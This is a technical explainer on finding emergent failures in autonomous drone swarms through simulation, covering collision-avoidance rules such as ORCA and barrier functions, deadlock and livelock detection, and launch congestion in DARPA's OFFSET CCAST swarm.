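# Simulation Search for Emergent Failures in Autonomous Drone Swarms

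## What a drone swarm is and why testing one drone is not enough

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate by exchanging information and making most decisions on board, without a pilot for each drone. The drones may be aircraft, boats or ground vehicles. Engineers test swarms in the field, but field tests are slow and expensive, so they also use simulations, in which a program moves virtual drones through a mission. Simulation search looks for failures by running the simulated mission many times, changing the conditions between runs, and keeping the runs in which something went wrong. Its main aim is to find failures caused by the drones' effects on one another, which can happen even when every drone has passed its own tests.

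In July 2025 the US Navy tested autonomous boats off California. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its starboard side, went over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported in August that rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, made the two boats. The Maritime Executive judged from the hulls' appearance that the drifting boat was Saronic's Corsair and the moving one was BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (*New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California*, 2025).

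Little has been explained publicly. One unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that faulty software and human error were to blame, and that the onboard systems and the external autonomy software had failed to communicate properly. The same person gave the same explanation for an accident a few weeks earlier, in which a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Reuters did not report whether the moving boat had received the stalled boat's position, or whether the two were coordinating at all, so the account does not establish whether this was a swarm failure in the strict sense. The case is still useful because a boat stalled alone on open water would have been only a nuisance, and the damage happened when a second boat failed to avoid it.

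Afterwards the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a control software supplier, according to two people familiar with the matter. Purchases of drone boats continued. By June 2026 Saronic held a production contract for the Corsair worth more than $400 million, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026). In September 2026 the Navy announced awards to three companies for 30 larger unmanned vessels, according to Ceder's *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026).

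### The control loop

On 27 August 2015, the robotics laboratory of the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, flew 50 fixed-wing drones together at Camp Roberts, in two groups of 25 and with only two operators, according to the US Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015). *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes the flight in detail. Launching took just over 28 minutes, and all 50 aircraft were then aloft for nearly 9 minutes and 45 seconds. The team had to remove one malfunctioning drone from the swarm manually and launch a 51st to reach 50. The laboratory then flew ten drones against ten in November 2016 and later had swarms play a form of capture the flag, according to a Naval Postgraduate School news item. It also supported a contest between the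 service academies in April 2017, for which Georgia Tech shared its simulation software so the teams could develop tactics beforehand.

Each drone in the 2015 flight repeated a cycle that is much the same, in outline, in any swarm:

1. It senses. GPS, a barometer and other instruments give the drone an estimate of its own position and motion.
2. It reports. The school's drones broadcast their positions ten times a second, and a status message with health flags and group membership twice a second.
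3. It receives the other drones' reports and builds a picture of where they all are. Between messages the software relies on dead reckoning, which means carrying each neighbour forward from its last known position and motion.
4. It computes a command. A behaviour program, such as one for following a leader, reads the picture and works out where to go next. In the school's system the result was a waypoint: a latitude, a longitude and an altitude.
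5. It moves. The autopilot steers for the waypoint, and the drone's new position goes into the next round of sensing and reporting.

A swarm's shared state is the set of positions, tasks and tracks that drones report to one another and act on. There is no master copy. Each drone builds its own version from the messages it receives, so the versions differ. Chung and colleagues measured how much this message traffic varied. Before the first launch, most of the aircraft were receiving 6 to 10 messages a second from each of the others. When 25 were in the air, almost no messages passed between them and the aircraft still on the ground. These drones cruised at 18 metres per second, so after a second without a message, a neighbour that has begun to turn may be several metres from its dead-reckoned position.

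Problems usually start at step 4, because the command has to serve conflicting aims. A drone should make progress towards its goal, keep its separation from other drones, and preserve cohesion by staying near enough to the group to communicate and act with it. A common design turns each aim into a velocity and adds them. Suppose another drone is hovering directly between a drone and its goal. The progress term is 5 metres per second forward. The separation term points backward and grows as the gap closes, until at some distance it also reaches 5 metres per second. The two terms then cancel, and the drone stops in mid-air, even though it could have reached its goal by going around the other drone.

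Nothing has broken in that example, and tuning the weights only changes the problem. With more weight on progress, the drone stops closer to its neighbour or hits it. With more weight on separation, the group spreads out and loses cohesion. The Camp Roberts team had a similar problem with separation. It kept its two groups of 25 apart for safety, and the radio links between the groups were weaker than the links within them. Chung and colleagues tentatively attributed this to distance.

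### Emergent failure

An emergent failure arises from interaction among drones, so testing any one of them alone would not reveal it. Many swarm accidents are not emergent failures. For example, the drone that misbehaved at Camp Roberts apparently had a fault of its own, which a good enough solo test might have caught.

The school's leader-follower behaviour is a clearer example. Each drone chose its leader by finding the highest member of the group in its own picture of the swarm. Chung and colleagues wrote that this "(ideally)" leads to a single leader. Suppose that drone A is flying at 100 metres and drone B descends from 115 metres to 85, while a fade in the radio link keeps B's messages from reaching A. A's picture still shows B as the highest, so A follows B. B's picture is up to date and shows A as the highest, so B follows A, and neither drone is leading. This case is hypothetical;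 Chung and colleagues reported no such event. But both programs run exactly as written, and either drone would pass a solo test of leader-following.

Testing one drone alone misses emergent failures because the other drones are part of each drone's environment. Testers can expose a single aircraft to gusts, darkness and a failing GPS receiver. They can even feed it recorded messages from imaginary neighbours, but a recording does not react to what the aircraft does. In a real swarm, drone A's movement changes what drone B receives, B's response changes what A receives, and the exchange repeats several times a second.

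The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the swarm. A swarm of *n* drones contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 drones make 45 pairs, 50 make 1,225, and 250 make 31,125. A swarm 25 times as large therefore has nearly 700 times as many pairs. Counting pairs somewhat overstates the difficulty, since two drones at opposite ends of a town may never affect each other, but it understates the difficulty more by leaving out larger groups. Three drones can jam in a space where any two would get past, and 250 drones contain over 2.5 million groups of three. Each group might also meet at different positions and speeds, and with different message delays. King, Jacques and colleagues (2020), in *Design and Simulation of a Wide Area Search Mission*, listed "infinite test spaces" among the reasons why cooperative unmanned systems are hard to test.

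Repeatedly flying the whole swarm is also impractical. Chung and colleagues calculated that preparing 50 aircraft would take more than 16 hours at 20 minutes of checks each. With three stations working in parallel and a lot of purpose-built software, they fit the checks into nearly four hours. They prepared 68 aircraft and had the full swarm in the air for less than ten minutes.

### Simulators, and what it means to search

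DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, worked with larger swarms in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to give small infantry units swarms of air and ground robots for fighting in cities. Its manager, Timothy Chung, had come from the Naval Postgraduate School's project. His briefing *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (Chung, 2021) laid out the planned steps: 50 vehicles would isolate an objective across two city blocks in 15 to 30 minutes, then 100 would conduct a raid, then 250 would seize eight blocks over four to six hours. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a swarm with its own software and virtual environment. For the final field experiment, at Fort Campbell in Tennessee, they combined their fleets into more than 300 vehicles and ran virtual drones alongside the real ones, according to DARPA's *OFFSET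 Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) examines how vehicles got in each other's way, which kept some of them from their assignments.

A swarm simulator runs the control loop's decision software, ideally the same code that flies on the real drones, but replaces the physical world with models. An environment model represents the buildings, terrain and weather. A vehicle dynamics model calculates how each drone moves in response to its commands. Sensor models turn the true positions into the noisy measurements a real drone would get, and a communications model determines which messages arrive and how late. The decision software then computes new commands, the clock advances by a fraction of a second, and the cycle repeats. Developers often assemble these parts from existing tools. D'Urso, Santoro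 and Santoro, in *Integrating Heterogeneous Tools for Physical Simulation of multi-Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, joined a physics simulator, the drones' flight software, a network simulator and a 3D display.

When nobody is watching the simulated runs, testers need a failure check, or oracle, which is a rule for deciding automatically whether a run failed. The rule might be as simple as "two drones came within two metres of each other". A check limited to collisions would pass the run in which A and B follow each other and get nowhere, so the choice of check determines which kinds of failure testers can find.

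More detailed simulations take more computing time. Chung's briefing described three levels of simulation. The heaviest had full sensor models, full rotor physics and a full environment. The middle one modelled cameras but no other sensors, and it approximated collisions. The lightest simplified both sensors and drones to handle hundreds of drones. Searching for emergent failures requires many drones and many runs, which pushes researchers towards the least detailed models. Simulators still face this trade-off. Zhang, Murphy and colleagues (2026), introducing a city-scale simulator called SADE-SIM, wrote that existing systems typically support few drones at once and also lack the fidelity to evaluate vision-based navigation or the way sensors degrade among buildings.

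Even a large set of simulations can miss rare failures if it isn't designed to search for them. *Employment of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Drone Swarms* (Gulosh, 2018), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, used 30,000 simulated missions in which drone swarms supported a Marine infantry company. Its statistical design spread a limited number of combinations of settings evenly over a large range of possibilities. The thesis measured how soon the company identified its first enemy fighter and counted the company's casualties. On average, the swarms let the company's fire support team engage twice as many enemy fighters as its existing drone did. This method is sound for testing whether swarms are useful, but an average can hide a rare disaster, and the design did not use problems found in earlier runs to choose later ones. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 missions, 30,000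 independent runs have only about a 26% chance of including it.

In a search, software uses the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next. It runs a mission and measures how near the mission came to failing, for instance by the smallest distance between any two drones. It then changes something, such as a starting position, the wind or the timing of a message, and runs the mission again. If the drones passed closer this time, it keeps the change and builds on it. People do something similar by hand. DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020) recounts that contractors received an analysis after each run and revised their strategies for the next, though their aim was to improve performance rather than to find failures. An automated search can go through thousands of such rounds. Its failure count cannot serve as a failure rate, because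 the search steers toward failures. If it finds 50 collisions in 1,000 runs, the swarm might still collide far less often in ordinary use.

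## How avoidance rules produce collisions, standstills and oscillation

Adding up velocities, as in the example of the hovering drone, is the simplest way to keep drones apart, but it offers no guarantees. Two other families of rules, velocity obstacles and barrier functions, come with proofs that drones will not collide as long as certain assumptions hold. Both can be decentralized, with each drone applying the rule for itself. But the proofs cover only collisions, so a swarm that follows either rule perfectly may still never reach its destination.

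### Velocity obstacles and the reciprocal rule

Suppose two drones 40 metres apart are flying straight at each other, each at 5 metres per second, and their centres must stay at least 2 metres apart. Drone 1 calculates its relative velocity by subtracting drone 2's velocity from its own, which gives 10 metres per second towards drone 2. The velocity obstacle is the set of relative velocities that would bring the drones too close within a chosen time τ, say ten seconds. On a diagram of velocities, it is a cone that opens towards drone 2, with a rounded tip. To be safe for the next τ seconds, the drones need a relative velocity outside the cone.

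In the original method, drone 1 assumes that drone 2 will hold its course, so it makes the whole correction. The smallest correction that works is about 0.5 metres per second, almost directly sideways, because the drones would meet in 4 seconds and need 2 metres of clearance by then. But drone 2 does the same calculation and dodges by the same amount the other way. The drones are now on course to miss by 4 metres, twice what they need. At the next update, each calculates that it could return to its straight course and still miss by 2 metres, provided the other keeps dodging. Both return, which puts them head-on again, and the cycle repeats. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, note this tendency to oscillate and credit later, reciprocal versions of the method with curing it.

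The best-known reciprocal version is Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, or ORCA, in which each drone makes half the correction. Dergachev and Yakovlev (2025), in *Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance With Model Predictive Path Integral*, give the condition that drone 1's new velocity *v* must meet:

(*v* − (*v*₁ + α*u*)) · *n* ≥ 0

- *v*₁ is drone 1's current velocity.
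- *u* is the smallest change that would move the relative velocity to the edge of the velocity obstacle.
- *n* is a vector at right angles to that edge, pointing outwards.
- α is drone 1's share of the correction: one half if the neighbour follows the same rule, and 1 if it is a fixed obstacle.
- The dot is the scalar product, which measures how far the bracketed difference points in the direction of *n*.

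On the velocity diagram, the condition limits the drone to velocities on one side of a straight line, a half-plane. Each neighbour adds another half-plane. The drone then takes the velocity closest to its preferred one that lies within all the half-planes. In the example, each drone moves sideways at 0.25 metres per second. The two changes add up to exactly *u*, so neither drone has an overcorrection to reverse at the next update, and the oscillation stops.

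ORCA assumes that every drone follows the same rule and has accurate positions and velocities for its neighbours. The drones also need a consistent way to break ties, because left and right are equally good when two drones meet exactly head-on. If both shift towards the same side of the sky, they are still on course to collide.

Dergachev and Yakovlev tested four methods on simulated wheeled robots with noisy sensing and motion. In one scenario, 2 to 15 robots started around a circle 12 metres across and swapped sides. In the other, 5 to 25 robots travelled between random points in a 20-metre square. A run succeeded if every robot got within 40 centimetres of its goal in 100 simulated seconds without a collision. The "neither" columns below show what remains after subtracting successes and collisions.

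| Method | Circle: arrived | Circle: collided | Circle: neither | Random: arrived | Random: collided | Random: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA adapted to wheeled robots | 74.3% | 0% | 25.7% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Each robot stays in its own buffered cell | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 85.4% | 0% | 14.6% |
| ORCA limits inside a sampling planner | 85% | 15% | 0% | 96.8% | 3.2% | 0% |
| The same planner with margins for noise | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

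The third method treats its measurements as exact, and its robots collided in 15% of the circle runs. Adding margins fixed this, but the margins are large: by Dergachev and Yakovlev's formula, the allowance for position error alone is about 35 centimetres, for a robot with a radius of 30 centimetres. Robots using the first method never collided, but a quarter of its circle runs still failed, often because the robots became "safely stuck". That figure probably overstates the method's failure rate slightly, because the test withheld some information about neighbours' motion that the method normally uses.

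### Barrier functions and the head-on standstill

A barrier function shows exactly how drones get safely stuck. It is a number measuring how much room two drones have left:

*h* = |*p*₁ − *p*₂|² − *D*²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the drones' positions, the vertical bars mean the distance between them, and *D* is the minimum distance allowed. The drones are safe as long as *h* is zero or more. To keep it there, the software limits how fast *h* may fall:

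d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

The left side is the rate of change of *h*, and γ is a positive constant that the designer picks. *h* can fall quickly when there is plenty of room, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as the room runs out. In the version that Grover and colleagues analyse, each drone takes half the responsibility for meeting this condition. Its task software proposes a velocity, and a safety filter replaces it with the nearest velocity that satisfies the condition for every neighbour.

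If the same two drones have *D* set to 2 metres and γ to 1 per second, each may approach at no more than (*d*² − 4)/(4*d*) metres per second, where *d* is the gap between them in metres. At 40 metres the limit is almost 10, so the filter changes nothing. At about 20 metres it falls to 5, and the drones begin to slow down. The limit is 2.4 at 10 metres, 0.75 at 4 metres and zero at 2 metres. Ten seconds after the filter first acts, the gap is about 5 millimetres more than the minimum, and each drone is moving forward at about 2 millimetres per second. The drones will never reach their destinations, although they have met the safety condition throughout.

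The drones don't go around each other because the filter selects the permitted velocity closest to the proposed one. The proposed velocity points straight ahead, and flying straight ahead more slowly is always closer to it than swerving is. The condition would allow a swerve, since it limits only motion along the line between the drones.

### Which standstills exist, and which ones last

Grover and colleagues proved that this standstill happens whenever two robots and their goals start on one line, with each robot's goal beyond the other robot. Making one robot more aggressive than the other does not prevent it, because the result holds however strongly each robot is drawn to its goal. They also showed that in such a standstill, the pull of a robot's goal exactly cancels the push from the neighbours at the minimum distance, much as the two velocity terms cancelled for the drone behind its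 hovering neighbour.

Standstills between two robots, however, are easily broken. Grover and colleagues showed that they form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen arrangement has zero probability of being one. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) cites an analysis by Jankovic, Santillo and Wang (2024), who identified the two-robot deadlock as an unstable saddle: the robots are drawn into it along the line between them, but small sideways displacements grow and carry them out of it. In the example, if the drones reached the 2-metre limit with their centres one millimetre out of line, they would slide around each other in under two seconds. A simulation without noise can therefore report a deadlock that wind would break up at once.

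In experiments with small wheeled robots, Grover and colleagues could not line up two robots accurately enough to produce a deadlock, so they placed the pair in a deadlock at the start. Three robots did deadlock, and someone had to step in to free them.

The balance of forces explains the difference. A stuck robot's proposed velocity must be a combination of pushes towards the neighbours at the minimum distance. If there is only one such neighbour, the velocity must point exactly at it. When two neighbours form a triangle with the robot, the velocity can point anywhere in the 60-degree wedge between them and the filter will still return zero, so a nudge or a small sensing error is not enough to free the robot. Aircraft can also climb or dive, so in open air at least three neighbours at the minimum distance are needed to block a solid cone of directions. Between buildings, or in an assigned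 height band, two may be enough.

The number of possible standstills also grows quickly with the number of robots. Grover and colleagues counted the contact patterns that a fully deadlocked group could form, where a pattern is the set of pairs standing exactly at the minimum distance. They found 1 pattern for two robots, 4 for three and 18 for four. Their lower bound for *N* robots, (*N* + 1)(*N* − 1)!/2, gives nearly two million for ten. Many of these patterns differ only in which robot stands where, and the count does not measure how often any of them occurs, but a large swarm has too many to check one by one.

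Some standstills are stable, meaning that a group pushed slightly away from one returns to it. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, draw on a 2020 proof by Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada that a related controller can produce such standstills at the edge of the safe region. That controller may relax its constraint on progress towards the goal, but not its safety constraint. When Zhang and colleagues simulated four robots using this controller to swap places across a square, the robots stalled near the middle. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives more general conditions under which these standstills form.

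### When no command satisfies every neighbour

The drones in the head-on example could always stop because the model lets them change velocity instantly, but real drones have momentum. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) models robots with limited acceleration. For these robots, the guarantee against collision holds only as long as the filter can find a command that meets every constraint.

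In a dense group, there may be no command that satisfies all of a drone's avoidance rules. Suppose drone B is flying in a line between A, which is closing in from behind, and C, which is braking just ahead. To do its share in avoiding each of them, B must accelerate by at least 1 m/s² for A and brake by at least 2 m/s² for C. It can't do both, and if other drones are above, below and beside it, it can't leave the line either. Fixed-wing aircraft like those at Camp Roberts are even worse off because they can't stop in the air.

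When the constraints conflict, the software still has to output a command. It can brake, but Rostomyan and colleagues point out that braking every time can itself cause deadlock. It can also miss the safety constraint by some amount, called slack, which the optimization penalizes. Rostomyan and colleagues use this second option, and prove that no penalty, however high, can always reduce the slack to zero, because robots can brake only so hard. They therefore enlarge the safety margin to absorb the slack, which uses up some of the space that a dense group is already short of.

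Avoiding one neighbour can also create a conflict with another. A swerve changes a drone's velocity relative to every drone nearby, so if drone A swerves to avoid B, it may end up on course to hit C. C then has to swerve too, perhaps towards D. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Relative Navigation in Unknown, Structurally Constrained Environments under Limited Communication* (2025) reports results for a system with its conflict-resolution module switched off, so that it relied on adjusting velocities and optimizing each robot's own path. Its success rate in a dense scenario fell to 12.5%, with frequent collisions and deadlocks.

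### Remedies and what they break

The simplest remedy is a small random push. It works on the delicate two-robot standstill, but Grover and colleagues advise against relying on it because the push can violate the minimum distance, and the same filter then resumes control and may return the robots to the standstill. Randomizing the starting positions doesn't always prevent deadlock either. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) did this in one of its two examples because symmetry encourages deadlock, and it reports occasional deadlocks in both.

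*LIVEPOINT* (2025) tries to prevent robots from getting stuck. It measures the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity. If the angle is near zero, which suggests a symmetric encounter, a robot changes its speed slightly so that one gets through first. The test follows the approach of *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023). However, the underlying theorem covers only two robots, and the angle alone cannot distinguish a head-on meeting from one drone catching up with another from behind.

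Traffic rules break symmetry without randomness. If every drone passes on the right, a head-on pair separates immediately. But a rule that drones must give way to traffic from the right fails when four drones reach a crossing together, since each has another on its right and all four wait. Zhang and colleagues argue that an earlier right-hand rule makes the system less efficient because it uses a chain of if-else conditions.

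A more deliberate version of the same idea makes the stuck robots circle each other. Grover and colleagues' algorithm detects the deadlock, rotates the robots around their common centre, exactly the minimum distance apart, until they have swapped places, and then lets them continue to their goals. They proved that two robots cannot fall back into deadlock afterwards, and they describe the three-robot case as a simple extension. The proof does not cover a fourth robot flying through the space the others need to circle.

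Zhang and colleagues have each robot make a detour that switches on gradually as its surroundings get more crowded. In their simulated swap, all four robots reached their goals, and did so sooner than with an earlier remedy that made them detour from the start. But if a robot's goal lies exactly in line with a neighbour, the detour constraint can leave the optimization with no solution. A separate rule outside the optimization then stops the robot and slowly rotates its virtual goal.

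Priority rules settle in advance which drone goes first, but if that drone breaks down, the others are left waiting for it. Rostomyan and colleagues avoid this by making priority a preference rather than a fixed order. In their simulation, two robots approached a crossing, and reversing the preference reversed the order in which they crossed. When the preferred robot failed 10 metres before the crossing, the other went ahead. If it had failed inside the crossing, the other would have stopped safely at the edge and waited for as long as the broken robot stayed there. Their guarantee covers any number of robots, provided one has preference over all the others, but they simulated only two. It also requires a central computer with access to every robot's state, which many swarm designers are trying to avoid.

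Planners look further ahead than avoidance rules do. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), the robots normally follow a learned policy. When a test detects a deadlock, a path planner takes over in a small region around them and plans routes for the whole group at once. *Virtual Traffic Lights for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) also leaves planning to the individual robots, but adds a central system that resolves conflicts. Over 1,000 simulated runs, it succeeded more often than the purely decentralized version at every group size from 2 to 10. The gap was widest with eight robots, where the success rates were 96% and 81% and the decentralized robots replanned their routes four times as often.

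The traffic lights reduced speed, since the hybrid system was faster only with fewer than five robots. Its success rate fell as the group grew, though it stayed at 90% or above until there were nine robots. No robot hit a fixed object in these runs, but that result does not cover collisions between robots. If the central system fails or its messages don't get through, the robots lose the component that resolves their conflicts.

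These percentages cannot be compared across papers, because the robots, layouts and definitions of success differ. Even within Dergachev and Yakovlev's comparison, the ranking changes with the layout, with the buffered cells second in the circle and last in the random square. A search for failures therefore has to vary the layout as well as the number of drones. Most of the tests also used ground robots or discs moving on a plane, and ten or fifteen robots counted as a large group, so the results are weak evidence of how 250 aircraft would behave.

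### Telling deadlock, livelock and waiting apart

A drone that has stopped short of its goal may be deadlocked, or it may just be letting another one pass. A failure check that confuses the two will either raise many false alarms or miss real failures. Dergachev and Yakovlev's time limit has this weakness because it counts every late run as a failure, whether the drones were deadlocked, were in a livelock (moving without making progress), or just needed another ten seconds.

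Grover and colleagues define deadlock more precisely, as a state in which the filter's command is zero although the robot's own controller still commands motion. A check has to use small thresholds instead of exact zeros, because drones like those in the head-on example keep slowing down without ever quite stopping. Even with thresholds, a drone that is only waiting its turn fits the definition. Rostomyan and colleagues' definition applies to the whole group and requires every robot to be stationary, with none of them through the crossing. That excludes ordinary waiting, but it also misses a run in which one robot gets through and the rest are permanently stuck.

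A simulator can better distinguish deadlock from ordinary waiting because it has access to every drone's software. For each stopped drone, it can record which neighbours are limiting the command. If B has stopped for A and A is still moving, B is probably waiting for A to pass. If A has also stopped for B, each is waiting for the other to move. Longer loops can form in the same way, with A waiting for B, B for C, and C for A. The check should report a deadlock only when a loop lasts longer than any normal wait, perhaps 30 seconds, because noise may still break it. For the same reason, periods when a vehicle in the OFFSET swarm could find no clear path, called blockages, are not necessarily deadlocks.

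Livelock needs a different measurement because none of the drones has stopped. Grover and colleagues left it out of their analysis because they had seen no oscillation in their simulations. A check can compare how far a drone has flown in the last minute with how much closer it has come to its goal. A drone that has flown 300 metres without getting closer is a good candidate for livelock. The check should measure the remaining distance along the route, not in a straight line. Otherwise it will flag a drone that temporarily moves away from its goal to get around a large building.

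## Congestion in DARPA's OFFSET swarm, in simulation and in the field

A drone is designed to stop when it can find no clear path, because moving on may cause a collision. But when dozens of drones take off together from one stretch of road, the waiting can drain their batteries before they reach their first task. Brown and Adams studied this problem in CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), the swarm that Raytheon BBN built for OFFSET. They simulated the congestion before the programme's final field experiment in November 2021, and afterwards compared the simulator with records from real vehicles.

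A human swarm commander gave CCAST orders, called tactics, such as surveilling a building. A program called the dispatcher passed each order to the nearest suitable vehicles, and each vehicle planned its own route. To afford a swarm of 250, the team had to use cheap vehicles, whose sensors and processors could not detect and dodge another drone fast enough. Outdoors, the drones therefore relied on GPS both to locate themselves and to keep clear of one another.

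### Too little ground for 240 vehicles

DARPA assigned the launch zone, and CCAST planned to bring 200 drones and 40 ground vehicles. The team gave each drone a safety distance of 1 metre and each ground vehicle 3 metres. Any two vehicles had to stay apart by the sum of their safety distances, so two drones needed 2 metres between them, a drone and a ground vehicle 4, and two ground vehicles 6. These distances were small compared with the GPS error, which could reach 5 metres. Two drones standing 2 metres apart could report positions up to 12 metres apart, or the same position.

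The team had to work this out for two places because the final experiment moved. In March 2021 it was still scheduled for that summer at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, according to Chung's briefing. DARPA had held an earlier experiment in the base's mock town, Leschi Town (DARPA, 2020). The final experiment eventually took place at Cassidy, a smaller and denser mock town at Fort Campbell.

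| | Leschi Town | Cassidy |
|---|---|---|
| Planned launch zone | 7.5 × 170 m of road | about 37 × 41 m, mostly a parking lot |
| Drones that fit | 112 | 192 |
| Ground vehicles that fit | 18 | 14 |
| Shortfall from 240 | 110 | 34 |

Even these numbers were optimistic. Earlier exercises had shown that vehicles often needed twice the minimum spacing to avoid congestion. A grid of 240 vehicles spaced 4 metres apart would cover 56 by 60 metres, more than twice the area of the Cassidy zone. The zone DARPA finally provided was about as large as planned, but most of it was a strip of road 6 metres wide and 142 metres long, with power lines beside it.

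OFFSET's other team, from Northrop Grumman, was also short of ground space. Its account, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), describes staff setting out quadcopters and rovers along the south road "using all available space". The team also tried the Hive, a trailer that stores and charges drones and launches them from its roof. DARPA put its capacity at up to 80 drones, but it had only two launch pads, so a mass launch would have caused congestion on the roof instead of the road.

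Drone light shows launch thousands of aircraft from closely packed rows, but the aircraft usually follow prearranged paths high above any obstacle. CCAST's drones flew to scattered buildings among trees and wires. They had to come back because a battery lasted 10 to 20 minutes and only a person could change it. Each drone normally returned to its launch spot, often while others were taking off around it.

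### The simulator and its definition of a blockage

CCAST's simulator was built on AirSim, an open-source drone simulator. It ran the swarm's own software with virtual vehicles and could work at several levels of detail. A configuration file gave each vehicle's type and starting position. The simulator reproduced the different drones' payloads but moved every type of drone in the same way.

After taking off, a drone climbed to its altitude and had to finish planning a route before it could leave. If its path planner found no route, or a moving object got in the way, the drone marked itself as blocked. Ten seconds later it cleared the mark and tried again. After three failed attempts it restarted the planning process, and it continued until it found a route or its battery ran low. If the battery ran low first, the drone returned home without completing its task.

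Brown and Adams counted blockages of the same drone as one if they came within ten seconds of each other. For each run, they totaled the blockages and the time drones spent blocked. The records do not show which blockages, if any, were true deadlocks.

### Two sets of 800 trials

In the first set, 60 drones went to 12 buildings in Leschi Town. Each building got five drones, four with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera. Brown and Adams varied the spacing between parked drones from 2 to 5 metres in 1-metre steps. They also divided the launch into 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 waves, 90 seconds apart, with drones for the farthest buildings launching first. They tested these settings on two selections of buildings, A and B, and ran each of the 40 combinations 20 times, for a total of 800 trials. The repeats differed partly because the path planner makes random choices.

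The second set moved to Cassidy. It used only one group of 12 buildings but compared two ways of parking the 60 drones, a square grid of six rows of ten and a hexagonal layout. The hexagonal layout shifts every second row sideways by half a space, so the rows can be about 13% closer together without bringing any two drones nearer than the chosen spacing. The set again had 40 combinations, with 20 runs of each.

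Brown and Adams set all the combinations in advance, so this was not a search. They tested only how 60 drones took off, with no ground vehicles and no commander to help them, whereas 240 drones and ground vehicles had caused the original problem.

Most blockages happened in or near the launch zone, just after a wave took off. Others occurred near the target buildings, and at Cassidy blockages rose again between 14 and 19 minutes, when drones were returning. Cassidy had many more blockages overall than Leschi Town. Brown and Adams attribute this to Cassidy's compact layout and smaller launch zone, although the sizes they give for that zone are inconsistent. The arrangement of the parked drones may also have contributed, since 32 of the 60 drones in Cassidy's square grid had neighbours on all four sides, while none did in Leschi Town's two long rows.

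Wider spacing reduced total blocked time at both sites, but increasing it beyond 4 metres made little further difference except for building set A. The hexagonal layout took up less ground than the square one but produced significantly more blockages and more blocked time. This may be partly because a drone in the middle of a hexagonal layout has six neighbours at the minimum spacing, compared with four in a square grid.

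Launching in waves helped up to a point. For building set A, total blocked time was lowest with two waves and rose significantly with more. For set B, it fell as the number of waves increased to three, then levelled off. At Cassidy, three waves did significantly better than either one or six. With six waves, the last leaves seven and a half minutes after the first, when some early drones may already be returning to the launch zone. Brown and Adams recognize that returning drones could meet a new wave, but they always launched waves 90 seconds apart, so the trials cannot show whether a different gap would have helped.

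The effect of the number of waves is also hard to separate from that of the mission plan, because each number needed its own plan, which changed the buildings that drones visited at the same time. Brown and Adams made only one plan for each number of waves and set of buildings. Repeating each plan 20 times shows how much its results vary by chance, but not whether another plan with six waves would have done better. They suspect that two of set A's buildings, on opposite sides of the street at the end of the launch zone, created a choke point. The sets looked similar beforehand but had different best numbers of waves, so a planner could not safely reuse the best number from one mission in another.

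The significance tests also need some caution. For Leschi Town, the published degrees of freedom fit a test on 20 summary values, one for each combination of spacing and number of waves, rather than on the 400 individual runs. Such a test cannot show whether the best number of waves depends on the spacing. Brown and Adams conclude that two waves always reduced congestion, which goes further than their Cassidy tests, where only the three-wave condition differed significantly.

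### Why fewer blockages could mean worse congestion

At Cassidy, drones parked 2 metres apart, the tightest spacing, had the fewest blockages for every number of waves, but they spent significantly more time blocked than drones parked 4 or 5 metres apart.

Drones stuck over the launch zone never travelled far enough to be blocked anywhere else. If, for example, 20 drones each hover there for 10 minutes, they add 20 blockages and 200 minutes of blocked time. If wider spacing lets 60 drones leave, and each waits 30 seconds at takeoff and 30 seconds near its building, there are 120 blockages but only 60 minutes of blocked time. The number of blockages rises sixfold even though the swarm is moving much better. The counting rule adds to the effect because it merges a drone's repeated failed attempts into one blockage, however long the drone stays stuck.

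The maps of blockages show the same pattern. The best Cassidy configuration, with a square layout, 5-metre spacing and four waves, had more congestion in the outer parts of the town than the worst configuration did, because more drones got there. In the worst configuration for Leschi Town's set A, where all 60 drones launched at once from 2 metres apart, new blockages kept appearing for 18 minutes, while in the best they stopped after the sixth minute.

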